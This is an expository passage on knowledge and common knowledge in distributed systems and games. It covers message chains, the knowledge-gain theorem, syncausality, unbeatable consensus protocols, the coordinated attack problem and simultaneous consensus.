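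They illustrate this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Suppose b holds a 1 and c holds a 2, which the group needs to play in that order. Player a can give only one hint. If a tells b about the 1, b will play it. But a can instead tell c about the 2 and rely on b to infer that she holds a 1, so one hint gets both cards played. This works if a's strategy is to give c the hint when b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that she has none.

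When b sees the hint to c, she knows that she has a 1 if ba is in the information perspective, but not otherwise. For a to know in advance that b will understand, aba has to be in the perspective too. Similarly, Ann needs to know that Bob knows her protocol before she can learn from an acknowledgement that he knows v = 1.

Some S5 properties fail in this logic. Suppose Bob knows Ann's protocol and she breaks it by sending a message when v = 0. The logic lets a player consider situations possible only if the actual course of events also fits the strategies the player knows. Because Ann has broken her protocol, Bob considers no situation possible, even though one in which v = 1 and she follows her protocol would fit all that he has seen and knows. Formally, he then "knows" every statement, including false ones, so the truth property fails. Players also do not always know what they do not know.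 If b does not know a's strategy, the accessibility relation lets b consider it possible that b does know it. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that this kind of introspection returns if all the strategies are common knowledge.

Sierra Miranda and Studer also apply the logic to a small consensus problem. Two players, a and b, have the inputs 0 and 1, exchange them over a reliable channel, and must settle on one of them. Player a chooses the minimum or the maximum and does not announce the result. They prove that a's choice is common knowledge if and only if a's strategy is, and conclude that consensus requires common knowledge of strategies. This conclusion depends on defining agreement on a value as common knowledge of it, and on b being unable to observe a's choice. If both players could see the output, it would be common knowledge whether or not b knew a's strategy.

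### How much a player remembers

A modeller must also decide how much of the past a local state records. Piccione and Rubinstein say that a player has perfect recall if all the histories in each of her information sets contain the same sequence of her own information sets and actions. This is stricter than the definition for local states, which requires only that the current state determine the earlier ones. In another of their examples, a player chooses between two actions and then moves again without remembering her choice. She passes through the same local states in the same order whichever action she chose, so she has perfect recall under the local-state definition but not under Piccione and Rubinstein's. If her strategy is deterministic and she knows it, she can work out what she did.

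If a player i with perfect recall knows a fact φ that stays true once it is true, such as "Bob has received the message", then i will always know φ. At any later point, every point that i considers possible comes after one at which i had the local state i has now. Because i knows φ in that state, φ was true at the earlier point, so it is still true and i still knows it.

The disadvantage is that the local states have to grow as a run goes on, which makes the system hard to analyse by computer. Huang and van der Meyden mostly use an observational semantics, in which a player's knowledge depends only on its current observation. They note that with perfect recall and imperfect information, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system satisfies a given formula, even in alternating temporal logic, which describes what groups of players can bring about and has no knowledge operators.

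Players with limited memory can lose knowledge. Suppose Bob's local state contains only the time and what he received in the last round. In r3 and r4, he knows at time 1 that v = 1, so he can acknowledge the message. At time 2 he is in the same local state in all four runs and no longer knows that v = 1. When Ann receives the acknowledgement in r4, she learns that Bob knew that v = 1, but not that he still does.

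A player without a clock may not even know how far the game has progressed. Piccione and Rubinstein's absentminded driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home. She gets 4 if she does, 0 if she takes the first exit, and 1 if she drives past both. The exits look alike, and she cannot remember whether she has already passed one. She gets 0 if she always exits and 1 if she never does. Her best plan is to exit with probability 1/3 each time, which gives her 4/3 on average. Randomising can help because a single play can pass through two nodes of the same information set. Some researchers rule such cases out. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), for example, assumes that every player always knows how many actions the players have taken.

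The driver's beliefs about which exit she is at are also unclear. The earlier definition of belief conditions a prior over runs on the player's local state. Every run passes through an exit, so seeing one tells her nothing about which run she is in, and the prior doesn't give probabilities for how far along the run she is. Piccione and Rubinstein consider two ways to assign these probabilities. Counting how often a driver with this plan is at each exit gives a probability of 3/5 for the first, because she always reaches it and reaches the second only 2/3 of the time. Dividing the probability of each run equally among the exits she reaches in it gives 2/3. They have no firm view about which method is right.

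The player can also choose how much to remember. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) studies games in which each player picks a Turing machine to play on its behalf. A player's payoff can depend on the machine's complexity, such as its running time or number of states. Halpern and Pass take the machine's state as the local state, so an information set consists of all the histories that end with the machine in a given state. The information sets therefore depend on which machine the player picks.

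In such a game, forgetting can be rational. Remembering nature's move raises the payoff in the forgetting game from 3 to 3.5 but requires an extra state. If the deduction for that state is more than 0.5, the player does better with a machine that forgets.

When local states are machine states, a player can also gain knowledge by computing. Suppose a machine reads a string of 0s and 1s, and its states record only whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s and whether it has reached the end. When it stops, it knows whether the string contains an even number of 1s, but not how long the string is or what the first digit was. If the local state contained the entire string, the player would know all of this before computing anything, just as Bob knew the prime factors of his 600-digit number. A machine that has the number on its tape but has not factored it would be in the same state for many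 other numbers, so it does not know the factors, though it can come to know them by computing.

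## Which messages must arrive before a player can know

Bob can compute whether his own input contains an even number of 1s, but he cannot compute the value of Ann's bit. To learn it, he needs something from her, usually a message. Which messages he needs depends on what he can tell about time. If he has a clock and knows how long delivery can take, he may learn something when no message comes. Without a clock he cannot learn this way, so the connection between messages and knowledge is simpler.

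### Order without a clock

In the asynchronous systems that Fagin and colleagues define, players work at arbitrary speeds and messages can take any length of time to arrive. A player's local state is its history, a complete record of its past, and its protocol determines which histories it can have. The system contains every run in which each player's history is allowed by its protocol and nobody receives a message before it is sent.

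A player may also pause at any point for any length of time. So for every run, there is another in which the same events happen at half the speed, and another with a thousand idle rounds after each event. The players go through the same local states in all these runs, so they cannot know the time.

They can still know something about the order of events. Leslie Lamport described this order in 1978, with a relation that Fagin and colleagues call potential causality. An event e potentially causes an event e′, written e → e′, in three cases:

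- e and e′ belong to the same player's history, and e is either the same event as e′ or an earlier one;
- e is the sending of a message and e′ is its receipt;
- there is an event e″ such that e → e″ and e″ → e′.

Suppose Ann tosses a coin, Bob locks a door, and no messages pass between them. In some runs of the system the toss comes first and in others the locking does, but each player's local state is the same in both. Fagin and colleagues show that even if the players pooled their information, they would know that event e happened no later than event e′ only if e → e′.

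When e and e′ belong to different players, e → e′ requires a message chain between them, which is a sequence of messages where each sender after the first has already received the previous message. A chain from Ann to Bob may pass through any number of other players. The causal past of an event is the set of all events that potentially cause it.

### The knowledge-gain theorem

In *How processes learn* (1985, with a fuller version in 1986), Chandy and Misra worked out how much communication a player needs before it can know a given fact. Fagin and colleagues state the main theorem as follows. If player i_k does not know φ at time m of a run, and K_{i_1} K_{i_2} … K_{i_k} φ holds at a later time m′, then between m and m′ a message chain has run from i_k through i_{k−1}, i_{k−2} and so on to i_1.

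For example, if Bob did not know φ this morning and Ann now knows that he knows it, a chain of messages from Bob has reached Ann since then.

The proof removes everything that could not have affected Ann. Assume that no chain runs from Bob to Ann between m and m′ in the run r. We build a new run r′ that matches r up to time m. After m, we keep only Ann's events up to m′ and everything in their causal past.

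The new run r′ belongs to the system. If we keep an event, we also keep everything the same player did before it, so each player's history in r′ is an initial part of its history in r. If we keep the receipt of a message, we also keep the sending of that message.

Ann is in the same local state at time m′ in both runs, because we have kept all her events. Bob does nothing after time m in r′, because any later event of his that we kept would have started a chain to Ann, and there is no such chain. So at time m′ in r′ he is still in the local state he had at time m in r.

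Suppose that at time m′ in r, Ann knows that Bob knows φ. She cannot tell r from r′, so Bob must know φ at time m′ in r′. But he is in the same local state there as at time m in r, when he did not know φ. This is a contradiction, so a chain must have run from Bob to Ann.

With more players, we repeat the deletion. Suppose Ann knows that Bob knows that Carol knows φ, and no message chain has run from Carol through Bob to Ann since time m. First we delete everything outside Ann's causal past. Everything Bob still does after time m is then in Ann's causal past, so any chain from Carol to Bob would continue to Ann, and we assumed there is no such chain. We then delete everything outside Bob's causal past, which returns Carol to her local state at time m.

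The proof requires that we can slow players down and delay messages, but not that we can lose messages. If every message must eventually arrive, we can deliver the missing ones after time m′ instead of deleting them. Fagin and colleagues conclude that the lack of a bound on delivery time matters, not whether delivery is certain.

The theorem also gives a minimum number of messages. A chain that passes through k players in turn, with no player appearing twice in a row, takes at least k − 1 messages. Common knowledge would require chains of every length, so no finite exchange can create it in such a system.

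### Losing knowledge

Players can also lose knowledge, and the chain then runs in the opposite direction. If K_{i_1} … K_{i_k} φ holds at time m, and i_k does not know φ at a later time m′, then a chain has run from i_1 to i_k between m and m′.

Chandy and Misra describe five processes in a line, numbered 1 to 5 here, that pass a single token back and forth between neighbours. Process 1 starts with the token. When process 3 holds the token, it knows that process 2 knows that process 1 does not hold it, because the token can return to process 1 only through process 2. Process 2 could not know this at the start, because process 1 held the token then. By the knowledge-gain theorem, a message chain must have run from process 2 to process 3, and the message that passed the token from 2 to 3 is such a chain.

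Suppose process 3 now sends the token back to process 2. Process 3 then no longer knows that process 2 knows that process 1 does not have the token, since process 2 may already have received the token and passed it to process 1. Chandy and Misra prove that a player can lose knowledge about the other players' local states only by sending a message, and can gain it only by receiving one.

The loss theorem gives a lower bound on the number of messages needed for mutual exclusion, a standard problem in which several processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. Suppose that process 2 will use the resource right after process 1. While process 1 is using it, process 1 knows that process 2 knows that process 2 is not using it. Process 2 loses that knowledge when it starts to use the resource, so a message chain must have run from process 1 to process 2. Under any protocol, k processes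 that use the resource one after another therefore need at least k − 1 messages.

Chandy and Misra also prove that in an asynchronous system no process can know that another has crashed. A crash is a fact about the crashed process alone, so the others could learn of it only through a message sent after the crash, and a crashed process sends none. Real systems detect crashes with timeouts, which assume a limit on how slow a process or a message can be.

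### When a chain is enough

A chain of messages from Ann must reach Bob before he can know her input, but the chain may not be enough, since her message might contain only the word "hello". In a full-information protocol, every message carries the sender's whole local state. Under such a protocol, if any combination of inputs is possible, player j knows player i's input exactly when a chain from i has reached j.

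If a message chain from i has reached j, then j knows i's input, because the first message of the chain contains that input and every later message contains everything in the one before. Conversely, suppose that no chain from i has reached j. As in the proof above, we delete everything outside j's causal past. This removes all of i's events, so we can change i's input as well. The players whose events remain have heard nothing from i, directly or indirectly, so they behave as before and j ends in the same local state. Since j's local state is the same for two different inputs of i, j did not know i's input.

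This does not follow directly from the knowledge-gain theorem, because the theorem's chain starts with a player who did not know φ at first, whereas i has always known its own input.

Ann and Bob's four runs follow the same rule. Ann sends nothing when v = 0 and both players have clocks, but Bob cannot conclude anything for certain from receiving nothing, because the channel can lose any message. He knows v in r3 and r4, the two runs in which a chain from Ann reaches him. Ann knows that he knows v only in r4, where the chain continues back to her. Bob would need a third message to know that she knows this, and their protocol does not include one.

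A local state in a full-information protocol gets longer with every message, but we can draw it as a graph. In *Unbeatable Consensus*, Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses (2014) use one node for each player at each time and one edge for each message that arrives. A player's view at time m is the part of this graph whose nodes have a message chain reaching the player by then, with the players' inputs written on the time-0 nodes. In r4, Ann's view at time 2 includes Bob at time 1, when he received her message. Bob's view at time 2 includes Ann at time 0 but not at time 1 or 2, so he cannot tell whether his acknowledgement arrived.

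### Learning from silence

The simple rule fails if the channel between Ann and Bob never loses a message. Bob can then tell from silence that v = 0, although no chain from Ann has reached him, because he would notice if a message were deleted or delayed.

Ben-Zvi and Moses, in *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, study systems in which all players share a clock, no message gets lost, and each channel from i to j has a known upper bound b_ij on delivery time. If no message that i could have sent at time t reaches j by time t + b_ij, then j knows that i sent j nothing at t.

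Players can agree to use silence as a signal. Suppose Ann promises to send Bob a message at every step until she learns φ, and then to stop. If she learns φ at time t, Bob knows it by time t + b, where b is the bound on their channel. If Ann has made the same promise to Carol, over a channel with the same bound, Carol knows at t + b that Bob knows that Ann knows φ. This requires no messages after time t, whereas in an asynchronous system it would require a message chain from Ann through Bob to Carol.

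To cover such cases, Ben-Zvi and Moses extend potential causality with a third kind of link, from player i at time t to player j at time t + b_ij, whether or not i sends anything. They call the resulting relation syncausality. Player j can know of an event at player i only if syncausality links that event to j.

The proof covers nondeterministic events, which are inputs from outside and messages that arrive earlier than their bound requires. Without this restriction, the statement would be false, because a player can know some things from the protocol alone. For example, if Bob always goes to bed by 9:30, Ann knows without any signal that he is in bed at 10.

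Nested knowledge no longer requires a message chain through all the players in order. Suppose that at time 0 Ann learns something unpredictable and immediately tells Bob and Carol. Her messages take at most 3 time units to reach Bob and at most 5 to reach Carol. Carol's message arrives at time 1. She knows that Ann has also written to Bob and that he must have the message by time 3. So at time 3 Carol knows that Bob knows, although the two have never communicated. Bob does not yet know that Carol knows, because as far as he can tell, Ann's message to her might not arrive until time 5.

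Ben-Zvi and Moses call the general structure a centipede. Its body is a sequence of syncausal links from the original event to the last player in the list. Legs run from points on the body to each earlier player in the list. A leg may use only the guaranteed bounds, because the last player must be sure that the information arrives without seeing it arrive. In the example, a leg runs from Ann at time 0, a point on the body, to Bob at time 3.

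Knowledge nested in this way provably requires a centipede, whatever the protocol, and in a full-information protocol a centipede is also sufficient. Every player in such a protocol sends a message at every step, so nobody is ever silent. The bounds on delivery times still matter, because a player can use them to work out what the others must have received by now.

All of this depends on guaranteed delivery. If the channel can lose messages, Bob considers v = 1 less likely when he receives no message, but he cannot rule it out.

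### Crashes and hidden paths

Silence is harder to interpret when processes can crash. In the model of Castañeda and colleagues, n processes work in synchronous rounds. In every round, each process sends messages to all the others, and these arrive in the same round. Up to t processes may crash. A process that crashes may still reach some of the others in that round, but sends nothing afterwards. So if Dan receives nothing from Ann in a round, he knows that she has crashed, but not which processes, if any, she reached in the round she crashed.

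In consensus, each process starts with 0 or 1. All processes that never crash must decide on the same value, and if all the inputs are equal, they must decide on that input. By the knowledge of preconditions principle, a process can decide 0 only if it knows that some process started with 0, and can decide 1 only if it knows that no process still running has decided 0.

Castañeda and colleagues turn these conditions into a protocol called Opt0, in which every process sends its whole view in every round. A process decides 0 as soon as it knows of a 0, which is exactly when a message chain from a process with input 0 has reached it. It decides 1 as soon as it knows that no process still running knows of a 0. To know this, it has to rule out chains that have reached other running processes but not itself.

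In a system of four processes, Ann starts with 0, and Bob, Carol and Dan start with 1. In the first round, Ann crashes and her message reaches only Bob. In the second round, Bob crashes and his message reaches only Carol. After two rounds, Dan has seen no 0, but Carol knows of one. As far as Dan can tell, Ann might have had a 0 and told Bob, who might have told Carol. Castañeda and colleagues call this possible chain of messages a hidden path, and Dan cannot decide 1 as long as there is one.

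A process's node at some time is revealed to Dan if it is in his view, or if his view proves that the process had crashed before that time. His view proves this if somebody in it failed to receive the process's message in the round ending at that time. A hidden path is a sequence of unrevealed nodes, one for each time from 0 up to the present. If every node for some time is revealed, Dan has all the information that any running process had at that time. If that information does not include a 0, no running process can know of a 0 later. Dan can decide 1 exactly when he knows of no 0 and every node for some time is revealed to him.

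In the example, Carol's message in the third round determines what Dan decides. It contains the 0, so Dan decides 0. If Ann had started with 1, Carol's view would contain no 0. Dan would then have Carol's state at time 2 and proof that Ann and Bob had crashed before then, so he would decide 1.

A hidden path at time m requires m different processes to have crashed, one for each earlier time. So if f processes crash in a run, everyone has decided by time f + 1.

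Earlier protocols that also stopped early used a simpler test, in which a process decides when it hears from the same set of processes in two consecutive rounds. Suppose one process crashes in the first round without reaching anybody, and in each later round, until t have crashed, another crashes after reaching everyone except Dan. Dan notices a new crash every round, so the simpler test makes him wait t + 1 rounds. With Opt0, he decides after three rounds, because by then the others have passed on the message he missed in the second round, and every node for time 1 is revealed to him.

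Halpern, Moses and Orli Waarts had earlier presented a protocol with the simpler test as unbeatable. A consensus protocol is unbeatable if no other consensus protocol lets every process decide at least as early in every run and lets some process decide earlier in some run. Castañeda and colleagues found an invalid induction step in the proof and showed that Opt0 beats the earlier protocol whenever 3 ≤ t ≤ n − 2.

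The proof that Opt0 is unbeatable uses knowledge directly. Suppose another consensus protocol is never slower than Opt0. A process with input 0 decides immediately in Opt0, so in the other protocol it must also decide immediately, and it must decide 0, the only value it knows of. A process that hears of a 0 from a running process must also decide 0, because the process that told it has already done so. So in the other protocol, too, processes decide 0 exactly when they first know of a 0. To decide 1, a process must therefore know that no running process knows of a 0, and in Opt0 it decides 1 as soon as it knows this.

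Processes need only report whether there is a 0 and who crashed when, rather than send their full views. These reports take a total of O(f log n) bits from one process to another.

The requirement changes in uniform consensus, where processes that crash after deciding must also agree with the rest, as they might have to in a database whose decisions outsiders can see. In the four-process example, Ann decides 0 at the start and then crashes. If her message had not reached Bob, the others would have decided 1. A process can therefore decide 0 only once it knows that some process that never crashes knows of the 0. It knows this if it already knew of the 0 one round earlier and has since told everyone, or if at least t − d others already knew then, where d is the number of crashes it is aware of. The second condition is enough because it and those others make t − d + 1 processes, of which at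 most t − d can crash. Hidden paths still determine when a process can decide 1, and everyone decides by time f + 2.

### Views in games and logics

A view can also serve as the information set in a game. *Synthesising Full-Information Protocols* (Berwanger, Doyen and Soullard, 2023) studies games in which players with a common goal play against nature for infinitely many rounds. In each round, every player receives an input and a list of players whose views she can currently see. A player's view contains her own inputs, the views she has seen, the views those players had seen, and so on. A strategy maps views to actions.

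Berwanger and colleagues study whether an algorithm can find a winning strategy. No algorithm can do so in every case when two or more players make decisions, but they show that one can when a single player acts and n observers only collect information. Even in this setting, one message can convey a lot of information. If the player receives nothing of interest for 100 rounds while an observer receives one bit per round, the number of information sets she could be in rises from one to 2^100 when she sees the observer's view.

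Berwanger and colleagues show that a finite game can represent the infinite one. Each position in the finite game records what the player considers possible, what she and an observer together would consider possible, and so on for larger groups. The computation required grows as a tower of exponentials of height n + 1 for n observers, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

Players in these games cannot choose what to reveal. A player may be able to influence whether communication takes place, but if it does, the other player sees the first player's entire view. This sets an upper limit on what honest communication can achieve, because if players can solve a task with unlimited messages, they can also solve it by sharing their views.

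*Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2025) instead makes sending and receiving part of the logical language. One operator describes what is true after somebody broadcasts a message, and another describes what is true after a particular player receives the next message in the queue. In the paper's podcast example, each episode comes out for everyone at once, but Alice, Bob and Charlie listen when they like. If Alice has heard the first episode, she does not know whether the other two have.

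In their logic, a player considers only histories in which the broadcasts are exactly the ones she has received. Suppose Alice has received the only broadcast and Bob has not. If we ignore Charlie, Alice considers three histories possible: Bob has not listened, he listened before her, or he listened after her. Bob considers only one history possible, the one with no broadcast.

This assumption is stronger than the one behind the four runs, where Bob receives nothing but allows that a message may have been lost. Under the stronger assumption, the actual history may not be among those a player considers possible, in which case the truth property fails. For example, if Bob has not listened, he "knows" that Alice has learnt nothing from any episode, even if she has. Balbiani and colleagues make the assumption partly to avoid a circular definition, in which what a player knows depends on which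 messages could truthfully follow, which in turn depends on what players know.

An earlier set of axioms covered formulas that are true in every situation before any broadcast. Those axioms let one rewrite any formula without the sending and receiving operators, so the operators add no expressive power. Balbiani and colleagues axiomatise the formulas that remain true after any history of broadcasts and receptions. In their system, one can no longer eliminate the operators, and the system is infinitary, meaning that a proof may need infinitely many premises.

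### Messages from players with something to gain

Balbiani and colleagues assume that every broadcast is true when sent. Chandy and Misra allow any protocol but treat it as given, and the processes in *Unbeatable Consensus* may crash but never lie. In a game, the system may also include runs in which players break the protocol. The proof of the knowledge-gain theorem still works, because it only deletes events and players can still stop at any point. So a message chain remains necessary, but it is no longer sufficient even if each sender claims to report its whole state, because the sender may be lying.

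Suppose Ann tells Bob that v = 1, and Bob passes this on to Carol. If players can send whatever they like, Carol knows only that Bob sent her a message. Bob may have made up Ann's message, or Ann may have lied to him.

Doubts of this kind accumulate along a chain. Suppose that channels lose nothing and that v is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Ann always sends Bob a message when v = 1 and cheats by sending one with probability 0.1 when v = 0. Bob passes any message he gets on to Carol, and if he gets none, he invents one with probability 0.1. As before, a message from Ann raises Bob's probability for v = 1 to about 0.91. Carol always receives a report if v = 1, but she also receives one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if v = 0, so a report raises her probability for v = 1 only to 1/1.19, or about 0.84.

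Dan treats a missing message as proof of a crash, but a process that prefers one outcome could withhold the message and look as if it had crashed. Equilibrium results for consensus therefore add assumptions about which crash patterns can occur.

What Carol can conclude therefore depends on the senders' payoffs. Suppose a penalty for false messages, like Ann's payment of 20 in the earlier example, leaves neither Ann nor Bob with a reason to break the protocol. The analyst can then return to the smaller system, which contains only the runs that follow the protocol. In that system, Carol knows that v = 1 when the message chain from Ann through Bob reaches her.

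## Common knowledge and the coordinated attack problem

Two divisions of an army, one commanded by Ann and the other by Bob, camp on hills on either side of a valley, with the enemy between them. The divisions win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone is defeated. The generals have no plan yet, and they can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other is attacking too. On this night, the messenger happens to get through every time. How long will it take them to arrange an attack?

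Jim Gray posed this coordinated attack problem in 1978, and *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes 2020) traces it, under another name, to 1975. The generals can never arrange an attack. Suppose Ann sends Bob a message proposing dawn. Bob would stay in camp without it, so Ann will not attack until she knows he has it. He therefore sends an acknowledgement. Bob knows she is waiting for it, so he will not attack until he knows it has arrived, which takes a third message. Ann then needs a fourth to know that the third arrived, and so on.

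### A joint attack on the four runs

If v = 1 means that Ann wants to attack, the protocol that produced the runs r1 to r4 is the beginning of this exchange. As we saw, the four runs at time 2 form a line in which at least one player cannot tell each pair of neighbouring runs apart, so v = 1 is not common knowledge in any of them.

Suppose Ann and Bob follow a deterministic rule that makes them both attack at time 2 in r4, where both messages arrived. Bob has the same local state in r3, so he attacks there too, and Ann must join him. Ann has the same local state in r2, so she attacks there, and Bob must join her. Bob has the same local state in r1, so they also attack in r1, although Ann did not want to attack and sent no message.

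Another message does not create common knowledge. If Ann confirms that she has received the acknowledgement, r4 splits into a run in which the confirmation gets lost and a run in which it arrives. Ann cannot tell these two apart, so the line now has five runs and still leads back to r1. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge and one link to the line.

### Why attacking requires common knowledge

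Halpern and Moses were the first to analyse the problem with a logic of common knowledge, according to *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026). They prove that whenever the generals attack under any correct deterministic protocol, they have common knowledge that they are attacking.

Let ψ be the fact that both generals are attacking. Under a correct protocol, ψ is true whenever either general attacks. By the knowledge of preconditions principle, each general therefore knows ψ when attacking, so whenever ψ is true, both generals know it. If ψ is true at one point, it is also true at every point that either general considers possible there, at every point that either considers possible from those, and so on, which makes it common knowledge.

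In the muddy children puzzle, k muddy children need only E^k of the fact that somebody is muddy. If enough messages arrive, the generals can reach E^k of many facts for any k, but no finite level is enough to guarantee a joint attack.

### The impossibility theorem

Halpern and Moses say that communication in a system is not guaranteed if two conditions hold. First, at any moment, it is possible that no further message will arrive. Second, a player who receives nothing during some interval considers it possible that nobody else received anything then either.

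Their theorem compares a run r with a silent run r⁻, which has the same initial states and clock readings, but where no message arrives before time t. A fact is common knowledge at time t in r if and only if it is common knowledge at time t in r⁻. So messages cannot make a fact common knowledge if it would not have become common knowledge without them.

The proof relies on the fact that when φ is common knowledge in a group, every member knows that it is. Any one member's local state therefore determines whether Cφ holds. If even one member has the same local state at two points, Cφ holds at both points or at neither.

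We now use induction on the number of messages that arrive in r before time t. If none arrive, every player has the same local state in r and r⁻, so Cφ has the same truth value in both. Otherwise, let t′ be the last time before t at which a message arrives. Suppose Bob receives one at t′, and let Ann be any other member of the group. Ann receives nothing between t′ and t. By the second condition, there is a run r′ that is the same as r up to t′, in which Ann has the same local state at t as in r, but nobody else receives anything from t′ on.

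Fewer messages arrive in r′ than in r, because Bob's last message is gone. By the induction hypothesis, Cφ has the same truth value in r′ as in the silent run. Ann cannot tell r from r′ at time t, so Cφ has the same truth value in r as in r′, which completes the proof.

For Ann and Bob, the proof goes from r4 to r3 to r2, the silent run with v = 1. Bob does not know in r2 that v = 1, so this fact is not common knowledge in r2. By the theorem, it is not common knowledge in r3 or r4 either.

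By assumption, the generals do not attack if no message arrives. In such a run, "both are attacking" is false, so it cannot be common knowledge. By the theorem, it is not common knowledge in any run. Since the generals attack only when the attack is common knowledge, they never attack.

This conclusion assumes that the generals start without a plan. If they had agreed the day before to attack at dawn whatever happened, they could do so without a messenger. If both can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. The theorem rules out only common knowledge that depends on communication.

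Aspnes gives a version of the argument that makes no assumption about silent runs. Each general starts with an input, 1 for attack or 0 for retreat. If no messages are lost, they must attack when both inputs are 1 and retreat when both are 0. We start from the run with two 1s and no losses, and delete messages one at a time, beginning with the last. We then change the inputs to 0 one at a time, and restore the messages one at a time. At every step, at least one general has the same local state before and after, and so makes the same decision. If the generals always agree, their joint decision therefore never changes, which contradicts the requirement that they attack in the first run and retreat in the last.

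### Uncertain delays

The theorem's proof never uses the first condition, that messages may stop arriving for good. The theorem therefore also holds if every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long.

Even a known limit on delivery time may not be enough for common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe a channel that delivers each message either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and both players know this. Suppose Ann sends Bob a message at time s, without writing the time on it. She can't be sure that he has it until s + ε. Bob can't be sure that she has reached that point until ε seconds after he receives the message, since she may have only just sent it. He may have received it as late as s + ε, so Ann has to wait until s + 2ε to be sure that he knows she knows he has it. Each further "Ann knows that Bob knows" takes another ε seconds, so the sending of the message never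 becomes common knowledge.

The sending does not become common knowledge here because the delay is uncertain. If every message took exactly ε seconds, the sending would be common knowledge at s + ε. The same would be true if the delay varied but Ann and Bob shared a clock and she wrote the sending time on the message.

More generally, a new fact must become common knowledge to all members of a group at the same instant, because each member's local state must change when it does. Practical systems always have some uncertainty about when each machine starts and how long each message takes. Halpern and Moses prove that in systems with such uncertainty, nothing becomes common knowledge that was not common knowledge at the start. Strictly speaking, this also applies to the muddy children, who may not all take in their father's words at the same instant.

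Computers nevertheless coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses explain that few tasks require exact simultaneity, and they define states weaker than common knowledge for tasks that don't. A fact φ is ε-common knowledge if, within some interval of ε seconds around the present, each member comes to know both that φ is true and that φ is ε-common knowledge. Formally, it is the weakest condition that satisfies this circular description. On the channel just described, as soon as Ann sends a message, it is ε-common knowledge that she has sent it. Players who must act within ε seconds of each other need ε-common knowledge. If delays have no limit, a still weaker state, eventual common knowledge, is the right one for actions that everyone must perform sooner or later.

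Failures can become ε-common knowledge even on a lossy channel. Suppose Ann and Bob have synchronised clocks and send each other "OK" every second as long as all earlier messages have arrived on time. If one of Ann's messages is lost, Bob stops sending, and a second later Ann knows that a message was lost. So this fact becomes ε-common knowledge, with ε equal to one second.

Halpern and Moses show that when messages may be lost, no protocol can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will attack too, even at a later time. Any plan to attack therefore carries some risk that one general attacks alone, and whether the generals should accept that risk depends on their payoffs.

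### Crashes in synchronous rounds

Processes can attain common knowledge if they communicate in synchronous rounds over reliable channels and at most t of the n processes can crash. The impossibility theorem does not apply, because a running process knows that its messages reach all the other running processes.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each start with 0 or 1, and at most one of them can crash. All three start with 1, nobody crashes, and after one round everyone has heard from everyone. It is still not common knowledge that somebody started with 1. Ann considers it possible that Bob crashed after his message reached her but before it reached Carol. In that run, Carol does not know Bob's input and considers it possible that he sent Ann a 0. If he did, Ann considers it possible that he did not crash, which gives a run without crashes in which Bob started with 0. Changing Ann's and Carol's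 inputs in the same way leads to a run in which everyone started with 0.

After a second round, this path no longer exists. If a process crashed in the first round, none crashes in the second, and the two survivors tell each other everything they know. If no process crashed in the first round, all of them already had all the inputs. So in every run, the processes still running at time 2 have seen the same set of inputs, and they all know this. The smallest value in the set is then common knowledge among them, and they can all decide on it simultaneously.

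If at most t processes crash, at least one of the first t + 1 rounds has no new crashes. In such a round, called a clean round, all running processes receive the same messages, so afterward they have all seen the same inputs. If t = n − 1, then n − 1 rounds are enough, because either one of them was clean or only one process is left.

In simultaneous consensus, all running processes must decide in the same round, on a value that at least one process started with. Yoram Moses and Mark Tuttle proved in 1988 that whenever a process decides on v in such a protocol, the running processes have common knowledge that some process started with v. They also showed that a full-information protocol reaches common knowledge of any fact about inputs and failures at least as early as any other protocol.

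Dwork and Moses studied the earliest possible time for simultaneous consensus in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment* (journal version 1990). With n processes, of which at most t can crash, it takes min{t + 1, n − 1} rounds if none crashes. Crashes can shorten this. Suppose there are ten processes and at most five can crash. A run without crashes then takes six rounds. But if four processes crash in the first round without reaching any other process, everyone left knows at time 1 that at most one more can crash. So either the second or the third round is clean, and the remaining processes can decide at time 3.

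Dwork and Moses call the number of rounds saved the waste of the run, because an adversary who wants to delay the decision wastes crashes by causing several in one round. The waste is the largest value of N(k) − k over all times k, where N(k) is the number of crashes that the running processes could jointly identify at time k. In the example, this is 4 − 1 = 3. If one process crashes per round, the waste is 0 and the running processes must wait six rounds.

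Simultaneity is expensive. When nobody crashes, the protocol Opt0 of Castañeda and colleagues, which lets processes decide at different times, takes only one round.

### Deciding with less information

In the protocol of Dwork and Moses, processes tell each other which crashes they have detected. Many practical protocols exchange less information, and *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) works out how early such protocols can decide. It starts with a knowledge-based program, whose tests refer to what a process knows. A process decides 0 if it knows that "somebody started with 0" is common knowledge among the running processes. Otherwise, it decides 1 if it knows that "somebody started with 1" is common knowledge among them, and if not, it waits.

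A process's knowledge depends on the contents of its messages and local state, so the same program produces different protocols for different kinds of messages. Alpturer and colleagues prove that if decisions do not affect what processes send or store, and the program produces a correct protocol, then no correct protocol that exchanges the same information decides earlier in any run.

In FloodSet, the simplest protocol studied, each process sends the set of input values it has seen. The textbook version decides at time t + 1. The analysis shows that it could decide at min{t + 1, n − 1} but never earlier, even if many processes crash in the first round.

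Having each process also count the messages that failed to arrive hardly helps. The count lets a process stop early only if it has heard from nobody and so knows that it is the only one left. Storing the counts for all previous rounds does not help further. A process that keeps its counts to itself may know that several others crashed early, but the remaining processes do not know that it knows this.

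Alpturer and colleagues therefore introduce SendWaste, a protocol in which each process does pass this information on. In round m, a process that misses h messages estimates the waste as h − m. It keeps the highest estimate it has made or received and sends it with the input values.

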